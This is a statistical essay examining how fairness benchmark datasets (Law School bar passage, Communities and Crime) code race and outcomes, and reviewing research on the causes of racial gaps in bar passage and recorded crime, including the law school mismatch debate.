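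The choice of coding can also decide whether the data pass the four-fifths test. US hiring guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines are not about bar exams, but fairness researchers often use the same threshold. The ratio of Black examinees' pass rate to the highest group's is 0.67 for first attempts, which is below the threshold, and 0.803 for eventual passage, which is just above it.

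Race coding also affects the KS distance, which many fair regression methods are designed to reduce. If LSAT scores in each group are roughly normal, with the means and standard deviations that Wightman reports, the KS distance is about 0.55 between Black and white students and about 0.35 between non-white and white students. A method that starts from 0.35 has a smaller gap to close, so its final KS distance is not comparable with that of a method that starts from 0.55.

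### Other targets in the Law School data

All the rates so far leave out people who never took the exam. Black students made up 6.8% of the study's participants but 5.9% of its bar examinees, and Wightman attributes the drop mainly to students who withdrew from law school. If the 6.8% applies to the 27,478 students who agreed to take part, about 57% of the Black students have a recorded pass. The same calculation for white students, who made up 82% of participants, gives a pass rate of about 83%. The gap is then about 26 points instead of 19, although Black students were only 2.5 times as likely as white students to have no recorded pass. These figures are rough because some students without a recorded pass are graduates whose results are missing, but they are closer to what a prospective student would want to know than the pass rate among graduates.

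Papers do not always make clear which bar result they predict. *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) uses a Law School file with 20,512 rows and a target called "Pass the bar exam", in which the rarer outcome makes up 5% of cases. That fits eventual passage, since 5.2% of Wightman's examinees never passed. Le Quy and colleagues use a target with nearly the same name, but it records first-time passage. Its pass rates are 92.1% for white students and 72.3% for non-white students, close to Wightman's first-time rates.

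OpenML's *Law School Admissions (Binarized)* replaces bar passage with whether the student's undergraduate average was above 3. If undergraduate grades are roughly normal within each group, about 74% of white students and 54% of non-white students are above that cutoff. The difference of about 20 points matches the one for first-time bar passage, so a researcher who reports only the difference would find the same gap in both versions. But non-white students miss the grade cutoff at 1.8 times the white rate, compared with 3.5 times for failing the bar exam on the first attempt.

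### The gap between communities

The Communities and Crime data have no individual outcomes, so the most direct measure of the gap is the correlation between each group's share of residents and the violent crime rate. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, this correlation is 0.63 for Black residents, −0.68 for white residents, 0.29 for Hispanic residents and 0.04 for Asian residents.

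In the original units, a correlation of 0.63 means that each additional percentage point of Black residents goes with about

0.63 × 615 / 14.2 = 27 more violent crimes per 100,000 residents,

where 615 and 14.2 are the standard deviations of the crime rate and of the Black share. A straight line through the data accounts for about 40% of the variation in crime rates between communities.

It is tempting to compare this with the Law School data, where Wightman found a correlation of only −0.21 between being Black and passing at the first attempt. But a correlation between two yes-or-no variables depends on how common each one is. If p is the share of examinees who are Black, q the overall pass rate and D the difference between the pass rates of Black and other examinees, the size of the correlation is

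r = D × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))).

With p = 0.059, q = 0.886 and D = 0.289, the correlation is 0.21 or 0.22. It is low mostly because so few examinees were Black. If half had been Black and each group's pass rate had stayed the same, the correlation would have been 0.34.

Classification papers use a yes-or-no target and two groups of communities. To define these, the table uses Le Quy and colleagues' thresholds of 0.7 for the scaled crime rate and 0.06 for the scaled share of Black residents.

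| | High-crime | Low-crime | Share high-crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" communities | 115 | 923 | 11.1% |
| Other communities | 7 | 949 | 0.7% |

The "black" communities are 15 times as likely as the others to be high-crime and 0.90 times as likely to be low-crime, a difference of 10.3 percentage points in either rate. The ratios for failing and passing the bar contrast in the same way. Although 89% of the communities in the "black" group are low-crime, reporting that 94% of high-crime communities fall in that group makes the relationship sound close to deterministic.

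### What counts as a Black community?

Le Quy and colleagues label a community "black" if its Black share of the population is above the median, which is about 3% in the original units. A town that is 4% Black therefore counts as "black", although the US population was about 12% Black in 1990. They describe the communities above the threshold as dominated by Black people, which is wrong for most of these communities.

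The summary statistics in the UCI Machine Learning Repository do not include the number of communities with a Black majority, but they do limit it. Cantelli's inequality states that in any distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of cases at least k above the mean is at most σ² / (σ² + k²). The mean share of Black residents is 9.3%, so a community at 50% is 40.7 points above it, and the limit is

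14.2² / (14.2² + 40.7²) = 10.9%.

That is at most 242 of the 2,215 communities in the unnormalized release. Even if all 242 were among the 1,994 in the smaller table, at least 796 of the 1,038 "black" communities, or 77%, would be less than half Black. The true proportion is probably higher, since the inequality allows for the most extreme distribution. "Communities with more than about 3% Black residents" would be an accurate label, but it would make the finding sound quite different.

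Splitting communities at 50% Black instead of at the median would give a larger gap in crime, but between groups of much less equal size. In a median split, the lower half of communities must average between 0% and 2.9% Black, so the upper half averages between 16% and 19%, a difference of 13 to 19 points. At 27 crimes per point, the gap is roughly 350 to 500 violent crimes per 100,000. With a cut-off at 50%, the upper group averages at least 50% Black and the lower group at most 9.3%, so the gap would be at least 1,100 per 100,000, if the straight line holds that far out. A median split gives more stable estimates because the groups are similar in size, but it puts towns that are 4% Black in the same group as towns that are 90% Black.

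Some fair regression papers instead split communities by the share of white residents. A town with a large Asian or Hispanic population then counts as non-white, though it may have hardly any Black residents and fall in the other group under Le Quy and colleagues' coding. The correlations suggest that this matters, because crime rises with the Black share, rises less steeply with the Hispanic share and is almost unrelated to the Asian share.

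The cut-off for crime is just as arbitrary. Antonucci and colleagues split the communities at the median crime rate, 374 per 100,000, so half of them are high-crime. Le Quy and colleagues use a threshold of about 1,700 per 100,000, so only 6% are. The pass-mark model can be used to estimate roughly how the cut-off affects the group gap. At the higher threshold, 11.1% of the "black" communities and 0.7% of the others are high-crime, which corresponds to an underlying gap of 1.2 standard deviations. With the same underlying gap and a cut-off at the median, about 73% of the "black" communities and 27% of the others would be high-crime. The difference would grow from 10 percentage points to 46, while the ratio would fall from 15 to less than 3.

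Antonucci and colleagues find no unfairness in the Communities and Crime data, but they measure it by how much the predicted probability changes when only the protected attributes change. Their model is a Bayesian network, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. In each of ten training runs on different parts of the data, the network made no use of the protected attribute once it had the other columns. On the Law School data, this happened in one run out of ten. The Communities and Crime result is consistent with the raw gap, since a model can ignore race and still predict far more crime in one group of towns. The network also used 20 other columns, cut each continuous one into four levels, and was trained on only about 1,800 communities, so it could easily have missed a weak direct link.

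### A baseline model on each dataset

Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 70% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They offer the results as a baseline for later work.

| | Law School | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Non-white | "Black" community |
| Accuracy | 0.907 | 0.968 |
| Accuracy of always predicting the common outcome | 0.890 | 0.939 |
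| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.701 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.194 | 0.040 |
| Equalized odds violation (0 to 2) | 0.504 | 0.451 |
| ABROCA (0 to 1) | 0.033 | 0.031 |

The third row uses the class shares in each full dataset. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases, so a model that always predicts the more common outcome would score 0.5. Neither model does very well on this measure. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot, at each decision threshold, the share of positive cases a model finds against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. On both datasets, the gap appears minor by ABROCA but serious by equalized odds. The two measures can differ because ABROCA compares how well a model ranks the cases within each group, while equalized odds depends on the single threshold the model uses.

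On the Law School data, among students who passed, the model predicted a pass for 99.6% of white students and 91.0% of non-white students. Among those who failed, it correctly predicted failure for 10.6% of white students and 52.5% of non-white students. The group labels appear to be correct, because these rates, combined with the pass rates in the file, imply a gap of about 20 points in predicted passes, close to the published 19.4. Swapping the labels would give white students the lower predicted pass rate.

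The same figures imply that the model predicted failure for about 1% of white students and 21% of non-white students, while the actual failure rates were 8% and 28%. The gap is about 20 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio of the non-white rate to the white rate rises from 3.5 in the data to about 17 in the predictions. A logistic regression normally predicts failure only when failure is the more likely outcome, which it rarely was for white students. Among students who went on to pass, non-white students were 20 times as likely as white students to be wrongly predicted to fail (9.0% against 0.45%).

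The published table for Communities and Crime swaps the two groups. In it, the model detects 0% of high-crime communities in the "black" group and 44% in the other group. But the other group has only seven high-crime communities in the whole dataset, and no fraction of seven or fewer equals 0.44, so the 44% rate must belong to the "black" group.

The remaining figures let us reconstruct the test set. Suppose it had 599 communities, 27 of them high-crime, with 25 of those in the "black" group and 2 in the other. Suppose also that the model found 11 of the 25 and neither of the 2, and raised three false alarms, all in the "black" group. Its accuracy would then be 580/599 = 0.968, and its balanced accuracy would be

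½ × (11/27 + 569/572) = 0.701.

Both match the published values to four decimal places. Only the gap in positive predictions does not quite fit, as it would be 0.046 instead of 0.040.

The equalized odds violation of 0.451 therefore consists of 0.44 from the detection rates and about 0.01 from the false alarms, and the 0% detection rate comes from just two towns. If the model had found one of them, the violation would have dropped to 0.07. If it had found both, the violation would have risen to 0.57, and the "black" communities would have had the lower detection rate. Even a model that finds 44% of high-crime communities in both groups would miss both towns about 31% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the detection rates differ. Another random split could just as easily have put one town or four in the test set. About one split in twelve would put none of the seven there, making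 the measure impossible to calculate.

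## Why do the gaps in the Law School data exist?

Differences in law school grades and LSAT scores account for most of the gap in first-time bar passage between Black and white graduates. Graduates with the same grades and scores passed at similar rates. This doesn't explain why the grades and scores differ. Researchers have disagreed about part of the reason since 2004, when Richard Sander argued that affirmative action lowered Black students' grades and pass rates.

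### What predicts a first-time pass

In the study by Wightman and Ramsey, Wightman fitted a series of logistic regressions to the first-time results of about 20,000 examinees. Each model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × grades + b₂ × LSAT + further terms,

where p is the probability of passing and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that variable rises by one unit.

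Wightman first modeled bar passage using three-year law school grades, adjusted for the strength of the school, and LSAT scores, which had the highest correlations with passing (0.41 and 0.30). Given one examinee who passed and one who failed, the model assigns a higher probability of passing to the one who passed 87% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in grades multiplies the odds of passing by almost 5, and the same increase in LSAT scores multiplies them by roughly 1.6.

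She then added other variables to this pair, one at a time. The table shows how much each improved the model's fit, measured by chi-square. A useless variable would improve the fit by about 1 for each coefficient it adds. Grades and LSAT scores together improve it by about 4,170.

| Variable added | Improvement in fit | Coefficients added |
|---|---|---|
| UGPA | 13.3 | 1 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 4.3 | 1 |
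| Family's socio-economic status | 0.5 | 1 |
| Law school cluster | 70.1 | 5 |
| Ethnic group | 28.2 | 4 |

UGPA has a correlation of 0.18 with passing, but it adds little to a prediction that already uses law school grades and LSAT scores. Family background, an index of parents' education, occupations and income, adds nothing. Wightman cautions that it could still affect who becomes a lawyer. Students from poorer families were less likely to reach law school, so family background may have had its effect long before the bar exam.

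The school cluster matters more, but the odds of passing don't follow the clusters' order of prestige. Wightman used cluster 3, mostly inexpensive public schools, as the baseline. Among graduates with the same grades and scores, the odds of passing were 0.66 times as high in cluster 2 as in cluster 3, 0.64 times as high in cluster 5 and 0.44 times as high in cluster 6. Clusters 1 and 4 did not differ significantly from cluster 3. The low figures for clusters 5 and 6 may be partly due to Wightman's adjustment of the grades, which probably corrects too little for the strength of a school. That would not explain the low figure for cluster 2, whose students had high scores.

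The odds of passing also varied with where people took the exam. Compared with the Northeast, the odds were twice as high in the Great Lakes and Midwest regions and 0.55 times as high in the Far West, which includes California. (Wightman's text gives 0.40 for the Far West, but her table lists that figure for the Northwest.) Wightman tested region and cluster in separate models, so some of the differences between clusters may be due to differences between state exams.

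### How much of the ethnic gap remains

The first column of the next table shows each group's odds of passing the bar exam on the first attempt as a multiple of white examinees' odds, calculated from Wightman's counts. The second shows her estimate of this ratio for examinees with the same law school grades and LSAT score.

| Group | Unadjusted | Same grades and LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.14 | 0.76 |
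| Hispanic | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Mexican American | 0.28 | 0.88 (not significant) |
| Asian American | 0.37 | 0.67 |

At the average grades and LSAT score of Black examinees, Wightman's coefficients imply a pass rate of about 71% for a white examinee and 65% for a Black one. At the averages for white examinees, they imply 97% and 96%. Without adjusting for grades and LSAT scores, the gap was 30.5 percentage points.

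Some of the remaining difference reflects where people took the exam. Adding ethnic group improves the fit by 28.2 without region in the model, but by only 16.7 with it. Large shares of the Asian American and Mexican American graduates took their first exam in the Far West. Wightman also checked whether grades or LSAT scores predicted passing differently across groups, and found no significant evidence that they did.

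Adjusting for LSAT scores alone leaves a much larger gap. Wightman split the examinees at the average LSAT score of the entering class.

| | Black, first attempt | White, first attempt | Black, eventual | White, eventual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT at or above average | 88.2% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.3% |
| LSAT below average | 57.6% | 87.0% | 75.1% | 94.4% |

Only 12% of Black examinees were in the upper half, compared with 59% of white examinees. If Black examinees had been divided between the halves as white examinees were, and their pass rate within each half had stayed the same, 75.7% of them would have passed at the first attempt. The gap would then have been about 16 points instead of 30.5. This adjustment is crude, because scores still differed within the halves. In the lower half, white examinees averaged 32.9 on the LSAT, and no other group averaged more than 31.

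The sociologist Clydesdale made finer adjustments in a study of whether students eventually passed the bar. His coefficients are roughly in standard deviations of an underlying score, like those of the pass-mark model in the previous section. Among students of the same age group and sex, the gap between Black and white examinees was 0.94. It fell to 0.80 when he added 14 questionnaire measures, including family background and planned study hours, and to 0.33 with the further addition of LSAT, UGPA and type of school. Once he added final law school grades, no significant gap remained for any ethnic group.

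These results are evidence against the explanation that the bar exam itself greatly disadvantages Black graduates. If it did, they would fail it much more often than white graduates with the same law school record. But law school exams resemble bar exams, and this comparison would not reveal a flaw common to both.

### Do law schools widen the gap?

The gap in grades is harder to explain than the gap in bar results. Among first-year students of the same age group and sex, Clydesdale found that Black students' grades were 1.13 standard deviations below those of white students. Adjusting for the questionnaire measures reduced the gap to 1.00, and adjusting for LSAT and UGPA reduced it to 0.64. In a smaller sample who answered further questions during law school, the gap was still 0.57 after he allowed for the quality of teaching, experiences of discrimination and events such as illness.

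Clydesdale concludes that law schools enlarge the academic differences students arrive with. He attributes this to stigma, arguing that low expectations in law school are harder for minority students to resist because they continue those the students met before it. As evidence, he reports that students who had experienced racial discrimination at law school had lower first-year grades than others of the same race with the same scores. He acknowledges that poor grades could instead have made students more likely to conclude that someone had discriminated against them. Students with more minority instructors earned slightly higher final grades.

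The gap in LSAT scores was about 1.5 standard deviations, wider than the gap in grades, so "enlarge" is too strong a word for these results. Clydesdale's evidence supports a narrower claim, that Black students earned lower grades than white students with the same recorded scores. Stigma could cause this, but so could at least two other factors.

One possible explanation for the gaps is that test scores are imprecise. Some students score higher on test day than their preparation would predict, and they make up a larger share of the high scorers in a group with a low average. Black and white students with the same score could therefore differ in preparation.

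The other explanation is that Black and white students with the same scores attended different schools. Affirmative action gave Black students access to more selective schools, so they competed for first-year grades against stronger classmates. Suppose each LSAT point below the school's average lowers a student's grades by 0.08 standard deviations. A student with a score of 33 would have an expected grade of −0.52 at a school with an average of 39.5, but −0.20 at a school with an average of 35.5. The 0.32 difference would be half of the 0.64 that Clydesdale could not explain, even if the student learned as much at either school. He obtained nearly the same results within each cluster of schools, but the largest clusters contain about 50 schools each, so average scores could still differ this much within a cluster.

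### The paths from race to the bar exam

Race can affect bar passage through several chains of events:

- Past and present treatment of Black families affects their wealth and their children's schooling, which affect UGPA and LSAT scores.
- Schools admit students on the basis of those scores, of race, and of qualities that the data do not record, such as the strength of a reference.
- The school attended determines a student's classmates and teachers, and therefore affects both class rank and learning.
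- Learning affects law school grades and the bar result. So do preparation, health and money, which the data record poorly or not at all.

Law school grades are a mediator in most of these chains, so adjusting for them removes the part of the gap that arises through them, including any harm done at law school. Wightman's adjusted odds ratio of 0.76 therefore does not estimate the total effect of race.

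The school attended is also a mediator, but it is a *collider* too, a variable that two or more others affect. Race, scores and unrecorded qualities all affect which school a student attends. Adjusting for school therefore brings a further problem, because students of different races with the same scores at the same school will probably differ in those unrecorded qualities.

Suppose 400 applicants have the same low test score, 200 in each of two groups. Half of each group have strong references, which aren't recorded in the data. Wherever they study, 70% of those with strong references will pass the bar, compared with 50% of the others. A selective school gives group 2 a preference and admits all of them, but admits only the group 1 applicants with strong references. The rest of group 1 attend a less selective school.

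| | Selective school | Less selective school | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70 of 100 pass (70%) | 50 of 100 pass (50%) | 120 of 200 pass (60%) |
| Group 2 | 120 of 200 pass (60%) | – | 120 of 200 pass (60%) |

Neither group membership nor the choice of school affects anyone's chance of passing. Yet within the selective school, group 2's pass rate is 10 percentage points lower than group 1's, and within group 1, the selective school seems to raise the pass rate by 20 points. Comparing the two groups at equal scores and ignoring the school correctly shows no gap here, but only because everyone got into some law school. If both schools had rejected the weaker half of group 1, the pass rates would again have been 70% for group 1 and 60% for group 2.

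Adjusting for school can also hide a gap. Suppose the selective school admits everyone in group 1 but only the members of group 2 with strong references, and that biased marking of the bar exam lowers group 2's pass rate by 10 points at each level of references. Within the selective school, 60% of each group then passes. Across both schools, 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 pass.

In Clydesdale's results, a significant gap appears only after adjusting for law school grades. Graduates of historically minority law schools were not significantly less likely to pass the bar exam than other graduates with the same entering scores, but they were much less likely to pass than those who also had the same law school grades. Clydesdale suggests that these schools gave passing grades more readily. But the same gap would appear even if they didn't, because grades are standardized within each school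 and these schools' students had low entering scores.

### Sander's argument about affirmative action

Sander's hypothesis is known as *mismatch*. Teachers aim their classes at the middle of the ability range, so a student whose preparation is far below that of classmates learns less than the same student would at a less selective school. Sander and Steinbuch (2020), in *Mismatch and Bar Passage*, give an idea of the differences involved. They use an index that runs from 0 to 1,000:

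index = 10 × (LSAT − 120) + 100 × UGPA,

with LSAT scores on the current scale of 120 to 180. At the University of Virginia in 2006 and 2007, 97% of white law students had an index above 800, while 72% of Black law students were below 760.

The argument has several steps, as Sander and Steinbuch restate it:

1. Black students entered most law schools with much lower scores than their classmates.
2. Black and white students with similar scores at the same school earned similar grades, so Black students' low grades resulted from preferences in admission.
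3. Black and white graduates with the same entering scores and the same law school grades passed the bar at the same rate.
4. When only the entering scores were the same, Black graduates passed less often.

Mismatch is meant to explain the last step. Black graduates passed the bar less often than white graduates with the same scores. If a selective school lowered a student's class rank without affecting learning, the student's chance of passing would stay the same, and this gap would not exist.

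Step 2 is evidence against another explanation, that black students may have had less preparation, less money or worse treatment than white students with the same scores, any of which could have lowered both their grades and their bar results. If so, they should have earned lower grades than white classmates with the same scores. Much of the argument therefore depends on step 2, and according to Sander and Steinbuch, it is the only descriptive finding that Sander's critics Ian Ayres and Richard Brooks disputed. The bar passage data alone are a poor test of it because they do not identify individual schools, but Sander also used a separate survey of law students.

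*Mismatch in Law School* (Rothstein and Yoon, 2008) describes how Sander calculated the effect. He first compared Black and white students to estimate how much attending a more selective school lowers grades. He then predicted graduation and bar passage from school selectivity and grades. Both coefficients were positive, but the one for grades was much larger, so he concluded that the harm preferences did by lowering grades outweighed the benefit of attending a better school. He attributed about half of the gap in bar passage to mismatch and the rest to entering scores. He also concluded from simulations that ending preferences would probably increase the number of new Black lawyers.

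The calculation treats grades as a cause of passing. Rothstein and Yoon object that, even among students with the same entering scores, abler students both earn better grades and pass more often, so the coefficient for grades overstates their causal effect. Wightman had similarly warned in 1998 that a student who moved to a less competitive school might earn higher grades for the same knowledge of the law, but that her models did not imply that this student would be more likely to pass.

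### The replies

Two replies from 2005, Ayres and Brooks's *Does Affirmative Action Reduce the Number of Black Lawyers?* and one by Daniel Ho, instead compared similar students at more and less selective schools. Ho matched students on many background characteristics. He argued against controlling for law school grades, because the school a student attends affects them. Neither reply found evidence that more selective schools reduced Black students' chances of passing.

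Rothstein and Yoon use a simple model to show why the two sides reached different answers. Let Y be an outcome such as bar passage, X the recorded scores, Z the qualities that admissions officers see but the data omit, B an indicator for Black students, and S the selectivity of the school:

Y = α + βX + δZ + γB + θS + ε.

Mismatch means that θ is negative. Comparing students of the same race and scores at selective and unselective schools gives

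θ + δ × (difference in average Z) + (difference in average ε).

Selective schools choose applicants with better references and other unrecorded strengths, so the second term is probably positive. The third may be positive too, if more able students are more likely to accept an offer from a selective school. The comparison can therefore hide harm, as it would in the example above if the selective school reduced learning.

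Comparing Black and white students with the same scores, whatever schools they attend, gives

θ × (difference in average S) + δ × (difference in average Z) + γ.

The difference in S is positive because of preferences. But γ here includes every other reason why Black students might do worse than white students with the same scores, so the comparison tends to exaggerate mismatch.

| Comparison | Who relied on it | Assumption about unrecorded differences | Likely error |
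|---|---|---|---|
| Similar students at more and less selective schools | Ayres and Brooks; Ho | Students at the two kinds of school do not differ in unrecorded ways that affect results | Understates mismatch |
| Black and white students with the same scores | Rothstein and Yoon, with the first comparison | Race makes no difference except through the school attended | Overstates mismatch |
| Students at the same school with different grades | Sander, with the second comparison | Nothing unrecorded affects both grades and bar results | Overstates mismatch further |

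Ayres and Brooks also tried to find students who could have gone to a more selective school but did not. They compared students at their first-choice school with students who had chosen another because their first choice was too expensive or too far from home. Sander used the same comparison in his reply. The comparison would remove the bias from admission if both groups had offers from equally selective schools, but Rothstein and Yoon point out that the data give no reason to think they did. The second group also came from poorer families with less educated parents.

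Rothstein and Yoon made the first two comparisons, expecting the true effect to lie between the two results. In the first, students at more selective schools were more likely to graduate and pass the bar. In the second, Black students were less likely to do so than white students with the same entering scores, but only among students in the bottom fifth of the class by those scores. In the other four-fifths, Black and white students with the same scores did about equally well. Since this comparison should exaggerate mismatch, the result is good evidence against large mismatch effects on Black students in the upper four-fifths.

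But that conclusion covers only a minority of Black students. If LSAT scores are roughly normal, with the averages and spreads that Wightman reports, about two-thirds of Black graduates were in the bottom fifth by LSAT score. The evidence about them is ambiguous. Few of them attended highly selective schools, and law schools rejected many white applicants with such low scores. The white students they admitted probably had unusual strengths that the data omit, like the students with strong references in group 1, and so would have done better than Black students with the same scores even without any mismatch.

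Even if mismatch exists, preferences may not reduce the number of Black lawyers. In *Affirmative Action in Law School Admissions* (2008), Rothstein and Yoon simulate admissions without regard to race. They find that race-blind admissions would exclude many Black students who would have become lawyers, far more than would newly pass the bar because mismatch had ended.

### Sander's answers and later data

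Sander (2005) replied that his critics accepted the basic facts, including that Black students were nearly two and a half times as likely as white students not to graduate. Agreeing on those facts does not establish what caused them. Sander and Steinbuch make a more relevant point by citing a 2018 reanalysis in which Sander reported errors in a leading critique. He found that the critique's results supported mismatch once the errors were corrected.

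They also quote a 2016 review by the economists Peter Arcidiacono and Michael Lovenheim, who call the evidence that less selective schools would raise Black students' bar passage "fairly convincing", especially for first attempts, but say the data may be too noisy for any firm conclusion. Much of the noise comes from grouping schools into six clusters. A student could be far below classmates at one school and close to the average at another in the same cluster, and the data would not distinguish the two cases. Errors of this kind usually make an estimated effect smaller than the true one.

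In its 1991 design, the Law School Admission Council planned to study whether students with the same scores would perform differently on the bar exam depending on their classmates' ability. It later removed school names from the data it released and did not standardize LSAT scores or UGPA within schools, so researchers cannot calculate how far a student was from the class average.

Sander and Steinbuch used records from three law schools. They report that students whose scores were further below their classmates' were much less likely to pass the bar at the first attempt, and that a student's relative position mattered more than the scores themselves. The racial gaps shrank substantially after they allowed for mismatch and LSAT scores, and virtually disappeared when they added UGPA. In the James G. Martin Center's *Law-School “Mismatch” Is Worse Than We Thought*, Sander estimates that mismatch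 can explain two-thirds to three-quarters of the Black-white gap, up from his earlier estimate of half.

These data measure mismatch better but cover very few schools. Two students with the same scores can differ in mismatch only if they have different classmates, so the evidence has to come from comparing the three schools or different years at the same school. If the most selective of the three taught less of what the bar exam covers, its students would look mismatched even if class rank had no effect on learning. One of the schools is in a state with a different bar exam, and the records for another include LSAT scores but not UGPA. On the other hand, more selective schools tend to attract students with better unrecorded qualities, which would make mismatch harder to detect. The result is evidence for mismatch at these schools but gives little basis for estimating the effect nationally.

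Data from many schools would help separate the effects of mismatch from those of differences in teaching. The State Bar of California has records of its examinees' backgrounds and results, and it considered a joint study of mismatch in 2006 and 2007. According to Sander and Steinbuch, a group of California law school deans and the Society of American Law Teachers urged the bar not to take part.

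## Why do the gaps in the Communities and Crime data exist?

Communities with a larger share of Black residents had more recorded violent crime, but they tended to differ from other communities in family structure and wealth too. These differences are so closely tied to race that a linear model predicts almost the same gap after researchers remove the column for racial group. The data can't show which traits cause crime, or to what extent past discrimination caused those traits.

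### Traits that go with violent crime

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists each column's correlation with the violent crime rate. The share of Black residents has a correlation of 0.63, which is not the strongest in the list.

| Share of the community, unless stated otherwise | Correlation with violent crime |
|---|---|
| Children who live with two parents | −0.74 |
| Children born to parents who never married | 0.74 |
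| Households with investment or rent income | −0.58 |
| Households on public assistance | 0.57 |
| People in owner-occupied homes | −0.53 |
| People below the poverty level | 0.52 |
| Unemployed people, among those in the labour force | 0.50 |
| Boarded-up homes, among vacant ones | 0.48 |
| Median household income | −0.42 |

A straight line based on either of the first two columns accounts for 55% of the variation in crime between communities, compared with 27% for a line based on poverty and 25% for one based on unemployment.

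Could a single trait account for the whole link between race and crime? If B is the Black share of the population, C the crime rate and Z the trait, the correlation that remains after a straight-line adjustment for Z is

(r_BC − r_BZ × r_ZC) / √((1 − r_BZ²)(1 − r_ZC²)).

This is zero only if r_BZ = r_BC / r_ZC. For poverty, the correlation with the Black share would have to be 0.63 / 0.52 = 1.21, and for unemployment 1.26. No correlation can exceed 1, so neither trait alone can account for the whole link. The share of children born to never-married parents could do so if its correlation with the Black share were 0.85. Several columns together might also account for it.

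This doesn't mean that family structure matters more for crime than poverty does. One year's poverty rate is a rough measure of hardship, and family structure may reflect long-term hardship better. Unemployment could discourage marriage and also increase crime. Crime could affect families too, since imprisonment takes parents out of their homes. The census came five years before the crime figures, but places with a lot of crime in 1995 probably also had a lot in 1990, so we can't tell from the dates which came first.

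Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to see how the columns depend on each other. They kept 21 columns with a correlation of at least 0.25 with their high-crime label, divided each into low and high values, and searched for the network that best fitted the data without becoming too complex. In that network, the two family columns, two-parent homes and never-married births, link directly to both race and the crime label. If the label has no other direct links, then knowing race doesn't help predict it in this network once we know the two family columns. That would match Antonucci and colleagues' result on the same data.

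The arrows in such a network show which columns help predict others, not necessarily which cause them. Le Quy and colleagues required the crime label to be an endpoint, so no arrow could lead from crime to family structure. They also split the columns at a scaled value of 0.5, which they call the median, but the actual median is 0.17 for never-married births and 0.25 for poverty. For these columns, the split only separates unusually high values from the rest, so the network could miss differences between ordinary towns.

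Le Quy and colleagues report that 92.4% of the communities with few two-parent homes are "black" under their coding, compared with 55.6% of the others. These figures can't both be right, because only 52.1% of all communities are "black", and the overall share must lie between the shares in the two parts. A normal curve with the column's mean and spread implies that about 28% of communities have few two-parent homes. If that estimate and the 92.4% figure are correct, the second figure should be about 36%. "Black" communities and the rest would then differ even more in family structure than the published figures suggest.

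### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) proposes that fair models should remove only the part of a gap that other variables can't explain. It illustrates the idea with an imaginary university with two programmes.

| | Medicine | Computer science | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women admitted | 120 of 800 (15%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |
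| Men admitted | 50 of 200 (25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |

The overall gap is 22 percentage points. It arises partly because most women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into, and partly because each programme favours men. To separate the two causes, Žliobaitė and colleagues average each programme's admission rates for women and men to estimate its rate without bias, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for the other programme. At those rates, the university would admit 24% of women and 36% of men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and they call the remaining 10 bad discrimination.

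The split depends on how we estimate the unbiased rates. If we used each programme's actual rate for all applicants (17% and 43%), the explained part would be 15.6 points and the unexplained part only 6.4. Medicine would look stricter than it is, because most of its applicants are women and the university is biased against women. Žliobaitė and colleagues avoid the actual rates for this reason, though they say there is no unique way to find the correct rates.

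Kamiran, Zliobaite and Calders returned to the subject in a 2013 journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. According to Le Quy and colleagues, it is one of the papers that divide the Communities and Crime data at a scaled Black share of 0.06.

The university example has only one explaining variable. Communities and Crime has dozens of candidates, and even 20 yes-or-no traits would produce over a million combinations for 1,994 communities. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*, use *propensity scores* to adjust for many traits at once. A propensity score is the estimated chance that a case belongs to a group, given its other traits. An adjustment of this kind usually works as follows:

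1. Someone chooses the explaining columns, such as poverty and unemployment.
2. A model estimates from these columns the chance that each community is in the "black" group.
3. The researcher sorts the communities into strata with similar scores. If the scores are accurate, the explaining columns have about the same distribution in both groups within each stratum.
4. The difference in average crime within the strata is the unexplained part of the gap.
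5. The rest of the gap is the explained part.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 communities in each group and two strata. In the first, the score is 0.2, so it contains 200 "black" communities and 800 others, with 350 and 300 crimes per 100,000 residents. In the second, the score is 0.8, so the numbers of communities are the other way round, and the crime rates are 950 and 900. The average crime rate is

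- 0.2 × 350 + 0.8 × 950 = 830 in the "black" group, and
- 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 900 = 420 in the other group.

The gap is 410 crimes per 100,000. Within each stratum it is only 50, so the explaining columns account for the other 360.

Calders and colleagues combined this adjustment with linear regression. Their models minimize squared error while requiring the groups to have either equal average predictions or equal average residuals, where a residual is the outcome minus the prediction. In the example, equal average predictions within each stratum would remove the gap of 50 but leave the 360. Equal average residuals would allow the whole gap of 410 but prevent the model from overestimating crime in one group and underestimating it in the other.

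Their experiments included crime prediction, and they report that the constraints controlled the effect of the protected attribute. This shows that the method works as intended, but it doesn't explain why crime differs between communities. The explained share depends on the columns chosen in the first step, and adding columns closely related to race usually increases that share.

Comparisons within strata also require communities from both groups in each stratum. If the 92.4% figure in Le Quy and colleagues' analysis is right, only about 40 of the communities with few two-parent homes are outside the "black" group. Any estimate for the most disadvantaged communities would then depend heavily on those 40.

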